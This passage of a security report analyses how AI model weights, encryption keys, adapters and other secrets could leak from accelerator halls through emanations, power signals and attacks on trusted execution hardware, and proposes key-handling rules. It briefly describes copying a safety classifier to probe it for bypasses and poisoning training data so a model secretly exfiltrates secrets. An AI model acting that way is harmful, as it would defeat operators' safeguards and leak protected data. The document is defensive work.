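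*Kraken* proposes getting around this by guessing one weight together with the combined contribution of the other seven, which reduces the search to at most 2⁴⁴ possibilities per weight. The paper describes this as feasible for a well-equipped attacker who wants only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that adapts a large model to a task.

*BarraCUDA*'s software tested about 35,000 candidates in six minutes. At that rate, testing 2⁴⁴ candidates for a single weight would take about 5,700 years, or almost six years with a thousandth as many traces to process. The method also works only if the contribution of the other seven weights stays constant from trace to trace, which *BarraCUDA* concedes might require tampering with the chip, for example with a laser. The alternative is to target the separate multiplications inside the Tensor Core, but the exact order of those calculations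 isn't public.

Another obstacle is that errors accumulate, because the attacker has to use the weights recovered from one layer to calculate the inputs to the next. Horváth and colleagues simulated the effect on the finished copy by adding random errors to image networks. MobileNet stayed above 77.8 percent accuracy only if the correlation between the stolen and original weights was higher than 0.9994. The best existing attacks reached 0.9975. DenseNet-121 needed only about 0.997 to stay above 80 percent, so the tolerance varies a lot between designs.

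An attacker could probably repair some of this damage with further training, as Brown and colleagues did with their compressed models. But retraining works on a finished copy, so it doesn't help an attacker who is stuck on the tenth layer because the first nine contain errors.

These obstacles are practical, and a better method could remove some of them. They protect the weights today mainly because the analysis takes so much work and the attacker must know so much about what the chip is doing.

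### What leaks more easily

An attacker can learn what kind of model is running, or how busy it is, without detecting single bit flips. In the *Kraken* antenna recordings, each generated token appears as a separate block of activity, so a listener can count the tokens. The blocks get longer when the card processes more requests together, though not in proportion.

The layers of a model also have recognisable patterns. Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, recorded an RTX 2080 graphics card from 2 metres away through a 16 cm drywall partition. They used the card's 1,700 MHz memory clock signal, which changes in strength whenever the chip reads or writes data. They could tell different types of layer apart by eye from the shapes in the signal, and the length of each shape indicated the layer's size. They could not recover any weights. Very short layers looked alike, and the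 method failed when the network processed very small images.

Manufacturers vary a clock's frequency slightly to spread its energy over a wider band, which helps a product meet limits on radio interference. In their experiment, Liang and colleagues worked out the pattern of variation and reversed it, which made the signal much clearer. A server that passes an ordinary interference test may therefore still be easy to eavesdrop on.

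Even very slow measurements can identify a model. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) took seven power and temperature readings a second from an Nvidia A40, a data-center GPU. From these they identified a model's family with more than 89 percent accuracy on average, and its number of layers and attention heads (parallel parts of a layer) with 100 percent accuracy. Their classifier chose among configurations it had seen in training, so an unusual design would be harder to identify. They took the readings through software on the machine, and Nvidia advised disabling such readings where security matters. But an outsider who can measure a single GPU's power supply might learn much the same.

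At the scale of a building, the clearest signal is training. Thousands of chips compute together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat the cycle about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a facility's power supply. From five minutes of data with at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They had no measurements from a real facility of this kind, but they cite an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a current probe on a GPU's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy.

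There is also some evidence from real data centers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reviews earlier studies. One found that batch size, the amount of data processed together, significantly changes the power use of servers with Nvidia H100 chips during training. Another measured power from single GPUs to racks or rows and could distinguish between the phases in which a language model reads a prompt and writes the answer.

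Shielded walls cannot hide a load that rises and falls once a second, because the changes appear in the power entering the building. Ordinary radio-frequency filters let such slow changes through. To conceal them, an operator would need to smooth the load, for instance with batteries. An operator would do well to decide early whether the timing of training runs needs to be secret, since even full TEMPEST shielding of the hall would not protect it.

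In the newest measurement, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues identified words in a model's output (*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, October 2026). They placed a probe under the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B. They then trained a neural network on about 85,000 traces recorded while the model wrote one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression". From a single new trace, the network identified the word 97.2 percent of the time.

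Another version of the attack could guess any of the 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary. For words it had not trained on, it never ranked the correct token in its top five guesses, but 67 percent of the time it ranked the token in its top 100. The team could also reconstruct the gist of the prompt, although all the prompts in that test had the same simple form.

This attack needs only one trace from the target because the attacker makes all the repeated measurements beforehand on their own device. That makes it faster than any attack on weights. But the test conditions were favourable. The processor ran at a fixed speed, an electronic trigger marked the right moment, and the training and test traces came from the same collection. The team did not test GPUs, and expects their higher speed and parallel operation to make the attack harder. The attacker also needs a copy of the model to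 practise on, which an outsider wouldn't have if the model is secret. For now, the attack is a greater threat to people who run open models on small devices than to an accelerator hall.

### From one card to a full hall

None of the experiments that recovered weights used a server-class accelerator, a dense rack or many machines running at once. *BarraCUDA* predicts, based on how the chips work rather than on measurements, that data-center GPUs would be vulnerable but more expensive to attack, perhaps requiring several probes for each chip.

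A rough calculation shows how distance and shielding would affect the *Kraken* attack. It assumes that the signal's power falls with the square of the distance, the background noise stays the same, and the attacker can record 100 suitable runs a second.

| Position of the antenna | Traces for the same result | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m, through glass (tested) | 2 million | 6 hours |
| 10 m | 200 million | 23 days |
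| 100 m | 20 billion | 6 years |
| 10 m, with 50 dB of shielding | 20 trillion | 6,300 years |

A better antenna would reduce these times. The distance rule is also uncertain this close to the card. *Kraken* puts the start of the far field at about 1 cm, based on the chip's size, but notes that other parts may be radiating. If the whole 30 cm card acts as the antenna, the far field begins at about 1.5 metres, and the measurement at 1 metre is a poor starting point for applying the rule.

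Other machines in the hall would add noise. If 10,000 similar cards are about equally far from the antenna and all radiate in the same band, each contributes about a ten-thousandth of the total signal. Where that noise dominates, it could multiply the number of traces an attacker needs by thousands.

A designer shouldn't depend on this, though. An attacker can use a directional antenna or hide a receiver near one rack, and the cards' clock frequencies may differ enough to separate their signals. Parallel work also provides less cover than one might expect. When *BarraCUDA* gave the Orin Nano 14 times as many threads, the number of traces needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000, because the chip could run only a few threads at once.

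Shannon's formula gives a firmer limit. However well an attacker analyzes a recording, it cannot contain more information about the weights than the path from the hall to the receiver can carry. If that path carries less than 3 kbit/s even when every machine is deliberately sending, the hall also protects a trillion-weight model against passive listening, as long as normal work doesn't radiate more strongly than the test machines. At that rate an attacker could still learn in well under a second how many layers the model has.

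## Following the keys out of the enclave and into the hall

A leak too slow to expose a model's weights can still expose a key in a fraction of a second, so shielding only the key-management rooms depends on keeping valuable keys out of the GPU hall. This is difficult because some machine in the hall has to decrypt the weights.

### One model load, step by step

Suppose an operator wants to load a checkpoint from the vault onto a group of accelerators. Only genuine machines running approved software should get the key, so the operator uses processors with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose contents even the machine's own operating system cannot read. A TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the chip and the software it has started. The load then takes five steps:

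1. In the enclave, the HSM uses the root key to decrypt the wrapping key.
2. The HSM uses the wrapping key to decrypt the checkpoint's data key.
3. A machine in the hall sends an attestation. A key server in the enclave checks it and replies with the data key, in a form that only that machine's TEE can decrypt.
4. The TEE decrypts the weights with the data key and sends them to the accelerators. The two ends of each link protect this traffic with session keys, which they create for the occasion and later discard.
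5. The accelerators keep the weights in their memory and exchange data with each other, using further session keys.

The root and wrapping keys never leave the HSM, but the data key enters the hall in step 3. On current Nvidia systems, it normally goes to the server's host CPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of speed and cost, explains that Nvidia's GPUs can run in confidential mode only alongside a CPU with its own TEE. The CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the public information about Nvidia's system as fragmented and incomplete, so an operator may have to ask Nvidia how its system creates and stores the keys for this second encryption.

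Step 5 depends on the hardware generation. The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, so confidential traffic between GPUs has to go through the host. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the later B100 encrypts NVLink. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now offers confidential computing across a whole rack of its Vera Rubin chips.

| Key | Where it exists unencrypted | For how long | What it opens |
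|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | HSM | Years | Every wrapping key |
| Wrapping key | HSM | Months or years | The data keys of many checkpoints |
| Data key | HSM, then every machine in the hall that loads the checkpoint | At least as long as each load takes | The whole checkpoint |
| Session key, host to accelerator | Both ends of the link | One session | The weights sent over that link in that session |
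| Session key, between accelerators | Both ends of the link | One session | The data those two chips exchange |
| Attestation key | Each processor with a TEE | The life of the chip | No weights directly, but its holder can pose as a genuine machine |

A terabyte takes 80 seconds to cross a 100 Gbit/s link, so the data key has to be available for at least that long. Unless the software erases it, the key stays in memory until something overwrites it or the machine loses power. Even a restart may not remove it at once. RAND lists an attack in which someone freezes a computer's memory with liquid nitrogen, restarts the machine and reads the keys left behind.

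### A long-lived key in the hall defeats the split

The data key is the weak point of this procedure. The operator creates it when saving the checkpoint, and it stays the same until the checkpoint is re-encrypted. The enclave's shielding protects the copy in the HSM, but identical copies in the hall have less protection. An operator who could reduce the hall's emanations enough to protect those copies would not need a separate enclave.

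A stolen key is harmless, however, without something to decrypt:

> harm = the attacker has a key and a copy of the data it encrypts

The encrypted copy, or ciphertext, is as large as the weights, so it is no easier to send out by radio. But an attacker can get it in other ways, since it may also be on backup disks or in rented storage. RAND warns of forgotten copies, including checkpoints left over from training, and cites several companies that threw away hard drives without destroying the data. The network cap that Thiergart and colleagues propose creates another opportunity to steal the ciphertext, because someone may have to carry a complete encrypted model out of the building on drives.

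An attacker can steal the encrypted data and the key years apart, in either order. They can copy an encrypted backup today and wait for a chance to learn the key, or learn the key first and wait for someone to lose a drive. Having the ciphertext also helps them find the key, because correlation analysis needs known inputs and the ciphertext is the input to decryption.

Replacing the wrapping key does not protect against a leaked data key, because the data key stays the same. The remedy is to re-encrypt the weights with a new data key and destroy every old copy, although the attacker can still read any copies already taken.

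### One key for the checkpoint, or one for each accelerator and load

The alternative is to keep the data key in the enclave and give the hall only keys that expire. A machine inside the enclave decrypts the checkpoint, splits it into the parts each accelerator needs, and encrypts each part with a new session key for its destination.

An example model has one trillion 8-bit weights, which fill 1 TB. Each running copy is split across 64 accelerators, with 15.6 GB on each, so a hall of 10,000 accelerators has room for 156 copies. The operator reloads every copy once a week for a year. In both designs, each accelerator decrypts its own part of the weights. The cipher is AES, the usual standard, which processes data in 16-byte blocks.

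| | One data key for the checkpoint | New key for each accelerator and load |
|---|---|---|
| Different keys used in the hall in a year | 1 | 520,000 |
| Accelerators that hold the same key | 10,000 | 1 |
| What one stolen key opens | The whole model | One sixty-fourth of the model |
| Stolen keys needed for the whole model | 1 | 64, one for each part |
| Ciphertext the attacker also needs | Any stored copy, from any time | Recordings of the right links during the right loads |
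| Blocks decrypted with one key | About 500 trillion in a year | About 1 billion |

The last row matters for passive listening because averaging repeated operations reduces noise. With the single data key, an attacker has up to 520,000 times as many operations to average, which could cut the noise by a further factor of about 720. But even a session key allows about a billion operations, and none of the GPU experiments that recovered weights used more than 20 million traces. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a trace covers much more than one block and a fast chip decrypts many blocks at once. Still, session keys alone don't rule out passive recovery. Changing the key after every gigabyte would reduce the count to about 63 million blocks per key.

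Session keys resist a covert channel no better than data keys do. Malicious code on the accelerators could send all 64 keys in about five seconds at 3 kbit/s. An attacker could collect the 64 parts from different copies of the model, even in different weeks, because the underlying checkpoint hasn't changed.

The main advantage of the second design is that the matching ciphertext is much harder to get than with a single data key, where one stolen backup is enough. In the second design, the ciphertext exists only on cables inside a guarded site, for a minute or two at a time, unless someone records it. An attacker would have to tap the links to all 64 parts and then get a terabyte of recordings out of the building.

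This protection uses computing capacity in the enclave. If the enclave encrypted each accelerator's part of the weights separately, reloading the whole hall would require sending 156 TB, which takes about three and a half hours at 100 Gbit/s. It would be faster to send one copy of the weights, which takes 80 seconds, and let the accelerators pass the parts to the other copies under their own session keys. In either case, the re-encryption machine handles unencrypted weights and data keys, so it is red equipment and has to be inside the enclave's shielding.

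### Recovering keys from emanations

RAND's 2024 report supports the reasoning behind the split and also identifies its main weakness. According to the report, many people consider it infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel, but such a channel can still reveal a key that decrypts the weights or grants access to them.

In the most relevant example RAND gives, published in 2016, Genkin and colleagues extracted decryption keys from a PC through its electrical emanations, from outside the room, with equipment that cost $3,000. RAND doesn't give the exact distance or the measurement time. The PC was using elliptic-curve cryptography, which machines also commonly use to receive a key over a network, as in step 3 of the model load. A host CPU in the hall may therefore be a more promising target than the accelerators beside it, especially if it uses the same private key for every load.

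RAND also cites a 2014 experiment in which Genkin, Shamir and Tromer recovered keys for RSA, another common encryption method, from the sounds a computer made. In an older case, the CIA studied the emanations of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. RAND expects accelerators to be more vulnerable than mature hardware because they are relatively new, and warns that they may leak cryptographic secrets as well as weights through temperature, sound and power consumption.

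This evidence shows that an outsider can recover keys through a wall under favourable conditions. It doesn't show how far the method would reach from a server in a crowded hall. A PC in an ordinary room is an easier target, since a server in a hall is farther from the attacker and surrounded by more noise and many similar machines. But an attacker needs only a few hundred bits, and recovering a key is much more useful than recovering a single weight. A designer therefore can't dismiss the risk to keys as they can the risk to the model itself, where an attacker would have to extract a trillion weights.

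HSMs are harder to attack than PCs. RAND describes breaking into HSMs, smartcards and similar devices as difficult but possible, and mentions drilling, electromagnetic probing, freezing and attacks based on timing or power use. It says that probably only large organizations that regularly carry out physical attacks would develop this skill, though a capable state could. Most of these methods require physical possession of the device, so guards and tamper detection are the first line of defence. An HSM may also leak at a distance, which is a reason to shield the room around it.

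### Attacks on confidential-computing hardware

The procedure for releasing keys also relies on TEEs, and researchers have recently broken several of them with cheap equipment. Two attacks published in 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, both use a small device that an attacker inserts between a server's memory module and its slot. SecurityWeek put the cost of the Battering RAM device at about $50. TEE.fail works on newer servers with DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

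Both attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt their memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. An observer can therefore see when a value repeats, and may be able to work out what it is. Intel's earlier technology for consumer PCs resisted this kind of attack because it varied the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues say that dropping this variation allowed processors to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Fixing the weakness requires new hardware.

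The team extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that the official checks rated as fully trusted. With such a key, they could sign an attestation for a machine with no protection. They also ran GPU work outside a TEE while passing the checks for Nvidia's confidential computing, partly by presenting the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own. In step 3 of a model load, the enclave could therefore send the data key to a machine the attacker controls, and the attacker wouldn't need to pick up any emanations to get it.

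In another test, the researchers attacked a blockchain network called Secret, whose machines all share one master key. They extracted one machine's private key, used it to obtain the master key, and could then read all the network's confidential data. A checkpoint key shared by 10,000 accelerators would have the same weakness.

These attacks need considerable access. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must compromise the operating system's kernel as well as insert the device, though the attack then takes only about three minutes. *TEE Anchor* concludes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack. Nobody has shown that an antenna could replace the inserted device. The memory signals that Liang and colleagues picked up through a wall revealed the shape of a model's layers but not the data. For now, the main defenses against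 these attacks are guards, inspections and trusted suppliers. A wall that blocks radio signals does little to prevent the attacks, though it may stop a hidden device from transmitting a stolen key.

Attackers can sometimes get the same secrets with software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the seed of the attestation key from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors without physical access, so an operator should not assume that an attestation key stays secret for the life of a chip.

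### What the chip makers exclude

The chip makers don't promise to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. The announcement covers fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. For GPUs, RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing did not yet protect against physical attacks, and in 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still described commercial threat models as excluding them.

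Schneier objects that secure enclaves are meant to withstand physical access. Chuang and colleagues blame the gap partly on how people use the technology. The makers designed server TEEs for data centers whose operators provide physical security, but many blockchain projects rely on them to avoid trusting the operator. An AI laboratory that runs its own hall is closer to the intended use, so the exclusion is less damaging for it. But the laboratory has to provide the missing protection itself, and the split reduces part of that protection in the hall.

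A valid attestation identifies a chip and its software but provides no evidence about emanations. It would look the same if someone outside were recording the chip's radio signals. Nvidia's GPUs turn off their performance counters in confidential mode to prevent side-channel attacks, but this only stops other software from taking measurements.

### What the SL5 Standard and RAND require of keys

Four controls in the SL5 Standard deal with keys and unencrypted data in the accelerators:

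| Control | What accelerators must do | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| SC-28(3), cryptographic keys | Store keys in a dedicated secure element that the host can't access, including an identity key that the manufacturer may build in | The chip still uses the keys in the hall |
| SC-8(1), cryptographic protection | Encrypt all traffic between chips, and block the host's access to memory before decrypting incoming data | Both ends of each link hold the session key |
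| IA-3, device identification | Authenticate each other and produce attestations without relying on the host | Every accelerator holds a permanent identity key |
| SR-9, tamper resistance | Protect every part that holds unencrypted confidential data, possibly by erasing the data when someone tampers | An antenna doesn't touch the chip, so there is no tampering to detect |

Current products don't meet all of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU's TEE for memory isolation and code verification, whereas under the standard the accelerator should control its own memory isolation. They advise operators to negotiate with chip makers early, because such features take years to develop.

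The standard's key controls protect keys against hostile software and against someone who opens the chip, but they do not limit emanations, which the standard leaves to its shielding requirements. This matters to an operator who adopts the key controls but replaces the standard's shielding with the split. The standard calls for weights to stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator, and an operator could comply by sending the checkpoint's data key to every accelerator's secure element. That may be reasonable behind full shielding, but under the split it puts a long-lived key in thousands of lightly protected devices. The draft sets no limit on how long a data key may last or how much data it may decrypt.

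RAND's rules become stricter with each level. At SL2, operators keep all keys in a key management system and never store them as plain text. At SL3, machines that hold encryption keys run no less-secure applications. At SL4, RAND wants the TEE to generate the key that encrypts the weights, never release it, and run only approved code that can't output it. RAND also wants the TEE to withstand physical attacks. The SL4 rule fits the split well because, if every TEE generates its own key, the hall's keys necessarily differ from those that open the checkpoints in the vault.

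RAND adds that at SL5, operators should have no way to recover a lost key, even if this means losing the data. A thief then has no recovery system to attack, but the operator could lose a model if one HSM fails. An operator who backs up the root key in a key ceremony departs from this advice and should treat each backup as another root key to protect.

### Rules for keys in the hall

The following rules would make the split defensible. They are design choices derived from the evidence above, not requirements of a published standard.

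1. Data keys for stored checkpoints never leave the enclave. The enclave decrypts each checkpoint and encrypts it again before sending it to the hall.

2. Each checkpoint has its own data key. One stolen key then exposes a single checkpoint and not a whole training run.

3. A session key serves one accelerator during one load, and the two ends replace it after every gigabyte or so. No two accelerators use the same key to receive weights from the enclave.

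4. Both ends create session keys from fresh random numbers and erase them as soon as the load is complete. They must not derive them from a secret that stays in the hall, since an attacker who had recorded the traffic could then decrypt it after learning that secret.

5. Saving a checkpoint follows the same rules in reverse. During training, weights also travel from the hall to the vault, often many times in one run. The accelerators should encrypt them with session keys, and the enclave should decrypt them and apply the long-lived data key. If the accelerators used the data key themselves, every save would expose it.

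6. The key server accepts only listed chips in known locations. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing checks of this kind in response to TEE.fail. The server should also compare each request with the planned loads and raise an alarm at any extra one. Adding a chip to the list should need two people, in line with the SL5 Standard's dual authorization for operations that involve keys.

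7. Cables that carry weights between the enclave and the hall get physical protection even though the traffic is encrypted. The SL5 Standard already requires hardened or alarmed conduits for Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a red zone. Equipment on the route should not store the traffic, because a stored load provides the ciphertext that a stolen session key needs.

8. After any suspected leak of a data key, the operator encrypts the weights again and destroys the old copies. A new wrapping key is not enough. Regular re-encryption is useful too, but only if the operator knows where all the old copies are, so the vault needs a complete inventory of them, including backups and drives in transit.

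The sixth rule is important because attestation keys are long-lived secrets that have to be in the hall. Every accelerator needs a permanent identity, and an outsider who learns an accelerator's key could try to impersonate it. A fixed list of chips doesn't stop this completely, since the impostor would claim to be a chip on the list. The location check and the comparison with planned loads make the attempt harder and more likely to be noticed. If possible, the key server should accept requests only over dedicated cables from the hall, so that an impostor would also have to be inside the building.

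Some operators can't follow the first rule, for instance because their software needs the data key on the host CPU. Those hosts hold the same secret as the HSM and need the same shielding. If only a few loading servers receive the data key and pass the weights on under session keys, the operator can move those servers into the enclave. If every host in the hall receives the data key, the whole hall needs the same shielding as the enclave, and separating the two saves nothing.

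## Other small secrets that are processed in the hall

Even if the only long-lived keys that enter the hall are the chips' identity keys, the hall still handles many secrets far smaller than a large model. Its machines run the training code, load small models and adapters, and process every customer's questions. Limiting the hall's total leakage to 3 kbit/s may protect a trillion weights but does very little to protect a few pages of text.

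### What the hall holds besides large models and keys

The sizes below are examples, and real ones vary widely. The lifetimes are rough judgments of how long each secret would be useful to a thief. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training starts.

| Secret | Example size | Useful lifetime | What a thief gains | Leak time at 10 bit/s | Leak time at 1 kbit/s |
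|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter | 100 MB | Months, or years if the base model is public | A specialised skill | 2.5 years | 9 days |
| Small specialised model or safety classifier | 1 GB | Until the operator replaces it, or longer | A working copy, or a filter to practise against | 25 years | 93 days |
| One page of a prompt or answer | 3 kB | Hours to decades | Whatever the customer discussed | 40 minutes | 24 seconds |
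| Description of a training method | 50 kB | About a year | Better or cheaper models from then on | 11 hours | 7 minutes |
| Training code | 2 MB | About a year | The same method, ready to run | 19 days | 4 hours |
| Hyperparameters | 5 kB | Months | Fewer expensive trial runs | 1 hour | 40 seconds |
| Evaluation results | 10 kB | Weeks or months | Early knowledge of a model's abilities and weak safeguards | 2 hours | 80 seconds |
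| Start, length and power of a training run | 100 bits | Months | An estimate of the model's size and release date | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

Published acoustic, optical and power-line channels have all reached 10 bit/s. At that rate, everything except the code and the two files of weights leaks within half a day.

These times assume that malicious code has already found the secret. That is easy for an adapter, which is a single file, but harder for prompts. The popular service in Brown and colleagues' example sends out so much text that a 1 kbit/s channel could carry only about one part in 280,000 of it, which is all the text that 360 users receive. An attacker therefore can't copy all of the service's text, but could have the code search for one customer's name and send only the conversations that contain it.

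Passive listening to prompts is harder. Horvath and colleagues compared antenna recordings of a desktop card processing one fixed input with recordings of random inputs, and found clear statistical differences throughout. This shows that the signal depends on the input, but they did not recover any text. They used 50,000 recordings and gave the card 32 copies of the same input at a time. A real server mixes different customers' prompts and usually processes each one only once, so an eavesdropper has few repeated signals to average.

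An attacker needs no malicious code for the last row of the table, because the site's power use already shows when training takes place. Multiplying the average power by the length of the run and the chips' efficiency gives a rough estimate of the total computation used.

To protect a 100 MB adapter for a year, the hall would have to leak less than 25 bit/s in total. For the 50 kB description, the limit is one bit every 79 seconds. When a signal is far below the noise, a channel's capacity is proportional to the signal's power, so each tenfold cut in capacity takes another 10 dB of attenuation. Protecting the adapter therefore takes about 21 dB more attenuation than meeting the 3 kbit/s target, and protecting the description takes about 54 dB more.

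### Adapters as a target

Training a low-rank adapter leaves the model's own weights unchanged. For each matrix of weights W, it produces two much thinner matrices, A and B:

> adapted weights = W + A × B

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in A, which equals the number of rows in B. At rank 16, the two thin matrices together contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent of the number in W.

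Real adapters differ greatly in size. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a report on experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, an adapter for a model of 8 billion weights has about 3 million numbers at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256. At 16 bits per number and a leak rate of 1 kbit/s, the smaller adapter would take 13 hours to leak and the larger 130 days. *Training Custom Adapters*, a guide for app developers, gives a size of about 160 MB for each of Apple's adapters, which would take 15 days to leak at the same rate.

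Adapters could become much smaller. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward if it succeeds. Thinking Machines estimates that each attempt teaches the model only about one bit, and finds that training a rank-1 adapter this way works as well as training the full model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason from 5.3 million attempts. If the estimate is right, everything it learned from them would fit in 5.3 million bits, which a 1 kbit/s channel could send in about an hour and a half.

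In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, which control how a fixed set of random matrices changes a model of about 7.6 billion weights. This raised the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 76 to 91 percent. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits, less than a 256-bit encryption key.

The improvement depends on the test conditions. In another set of experiments, training 13 numbers raised the same model's GSM8K score from 88.2 to 91.8 percent. Its average across six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, while full training raised it to 55.2 percent. Morris and colleagues note that the model's original training data may have included similar problems, so the 13 numbers may mostly bring out an ability it already had.

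Such a tiny adapter is hardly worth stealing, since anyone with the public model and the public test problems can train one. An adapter that contains knowledge from private data is more valuable, but it also has to be larger. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, teaching a model by example took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Thinking Machines found that adapters learn less efficiently once the data exceeds their capacity. For a commercially valuable adapter, tens or hundreds of megabytes is therefore a more realistic planning figure than 26 bytes.

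An adapter is useless without its base model, much as a key is useless without the ciphertext. If the base model is public, a thief needs to steal only the adapter. If it is secret, the thief also has to steal a trillion weights, so the base model's size protects the adapter too. Adapters that customers have built on public models are therefore most at risk. Thinking Machines points out that one server can keep many adapters in memory and use them at the same time, so a single compromised server could expose many customers.

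An adapter can remain useful after its base model is replaced. Each of Apple's adapters worked with only one version of the language model on its devices, and developers had to retrain them whenever that model changed. Apple staff told developers in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* that support had ended with version 27 of its operating systems, and Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* lists version 26 as the last release of the training tools. A legitimate developer then has to start again, but a thief with a stolen adapter for a public model can keep using it with the old version of that model.

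Passive listening is also less impractical against adapters than against large models. Horvath and colleagues assume an attacker who identifies a public base model from its emissions and then recovers only the adapter. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million numbers. If each takes five minutes of computing, as in the earlier attack with a probe on a small chip, the analysis would take about 28 years on one GPU, or ten days on 1,000. This is a best case for the attacker, because the circuits that run large models are much harder to analyse.

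Adding the adapter to the base weights before loading them would not hide it completely. An attacker who knows the base model can subtract its weights, and 16 suitable rows and 16 suitable columns are enough to reconstruct a rank-16 difference. Rounding errors would make the copy less exact.

### Small models and safety classifiers

An operator may run a small model, called a safety classifier, to block dangerous prompts and answers. A thief with a copy could test millions of phrasings in private and send the real service only those that pass. The classifier may therefore be worth stealing even if it has no other use.

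A classifier with a billion weights takes 93 days to leak at 1 kbit/s if each weight is stored in 8 bits, and about 13 days if the weights are compressed to 1.15 bits each. Brown and colleagues got their best compression result on a model of about this size, so the shorter time is a realistic risk. Compression might change the classifier's decisions in borderline cases, which matter most to someone trying to get past it. Replacing the classifier regularly would limit the damage if the new version fails on different phrasings from the old one.

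### RAND's report on algorithmic insights

Training methods, code and hyperparameters are examples of algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's five security levels from model weights to these secrets.

They found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Some of the most valuable insights are also the most compact. A complete training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code, but a competent rival may need only the idea behind it. Workshop participants said that even the attention mechanism behind modern language models could have leaked in an overheard phone call.

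Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept the common view that full weights are too large to steal through side channels. But they think insights are small enough to make such an attack more feasible, especially if it targets keys or passwords for the systems that store those insights. Their argument, like the split itself, is based on size, and they did not measure any emanations.

The report lists 44 ways to steal insights, of which 38 come from RAND's 2024 work on weights. Five of the six new ones rely on people, or on watching and listening: former employees, skilful questioning, surveillance from outside or inside a building, and looking over someone's shoulder. In the sixth, an attacker contaminates a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less protected place or hides them in its answers. This attack could matter in the hall because a capable model could find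 a valuable 50 kB document among millions of files.

Protection against emanations appears at the two highest levels. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include deliberate noise, radio monitoring, and shielded rooms or racks for particularly sensitive systems, such as key servers, training clusters and meeting rooms. At level 5, they place the most valuable insights in isolated facilities built to the US standard for rooms that handle the country's most sensitive intelligence.

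The benchmark includes training clusters, which counts against a design that shields only keys and stored checkpoints. But it doesn't require shielding for every cluster or specify how much attenuation is enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also let each organisation decide which insights need protection and at what level. An operator might choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, and would then have no reason to shield the hall to protect the insights.

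An operator might make that choice because a shield around the hall protects only one of the places where an insight exists. Under RAND's 2024 benchmark, weights stay on servers and off laptops from level 2 upward, which rules out many attacks at once. Insights can't be confined this way because they are also in documents, messages and researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on dividing the knowledge, so that no one person or system has all of it.

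Stolen weights immediately give the thief a working copy of one model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A method that halves the computing needed for training is therefore worth roughly eight months of average progress, or less if the field now moves faster.

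### Would a spy bother with the hall?

Shielding the hall may achieve little if a spy can bribe an employee or photograph a screen. RAND's evidence supports much of this objection. The twenty experts who contributed to its May 2025 workshop rated getting secrets through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with $1 billion. Many of these routes depend on ordinary mistakes, such as talking too freely at a conference.

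Some of the experts with backgrounds in conventional cybersecurity questioned whether shielding was necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence world considered it essential against states. Only one of the 20 listed expertise in radio attacks. The participants rated each attack's feasibility, but not its cost or the attacker's risk of being caught. A recruited employee may confess or turn out to be working for the other side, whereas an antenna in a rented office may leave no trace. The ratings don't establish that recruiting people is cheaper than using an antenna, though that is plausible.

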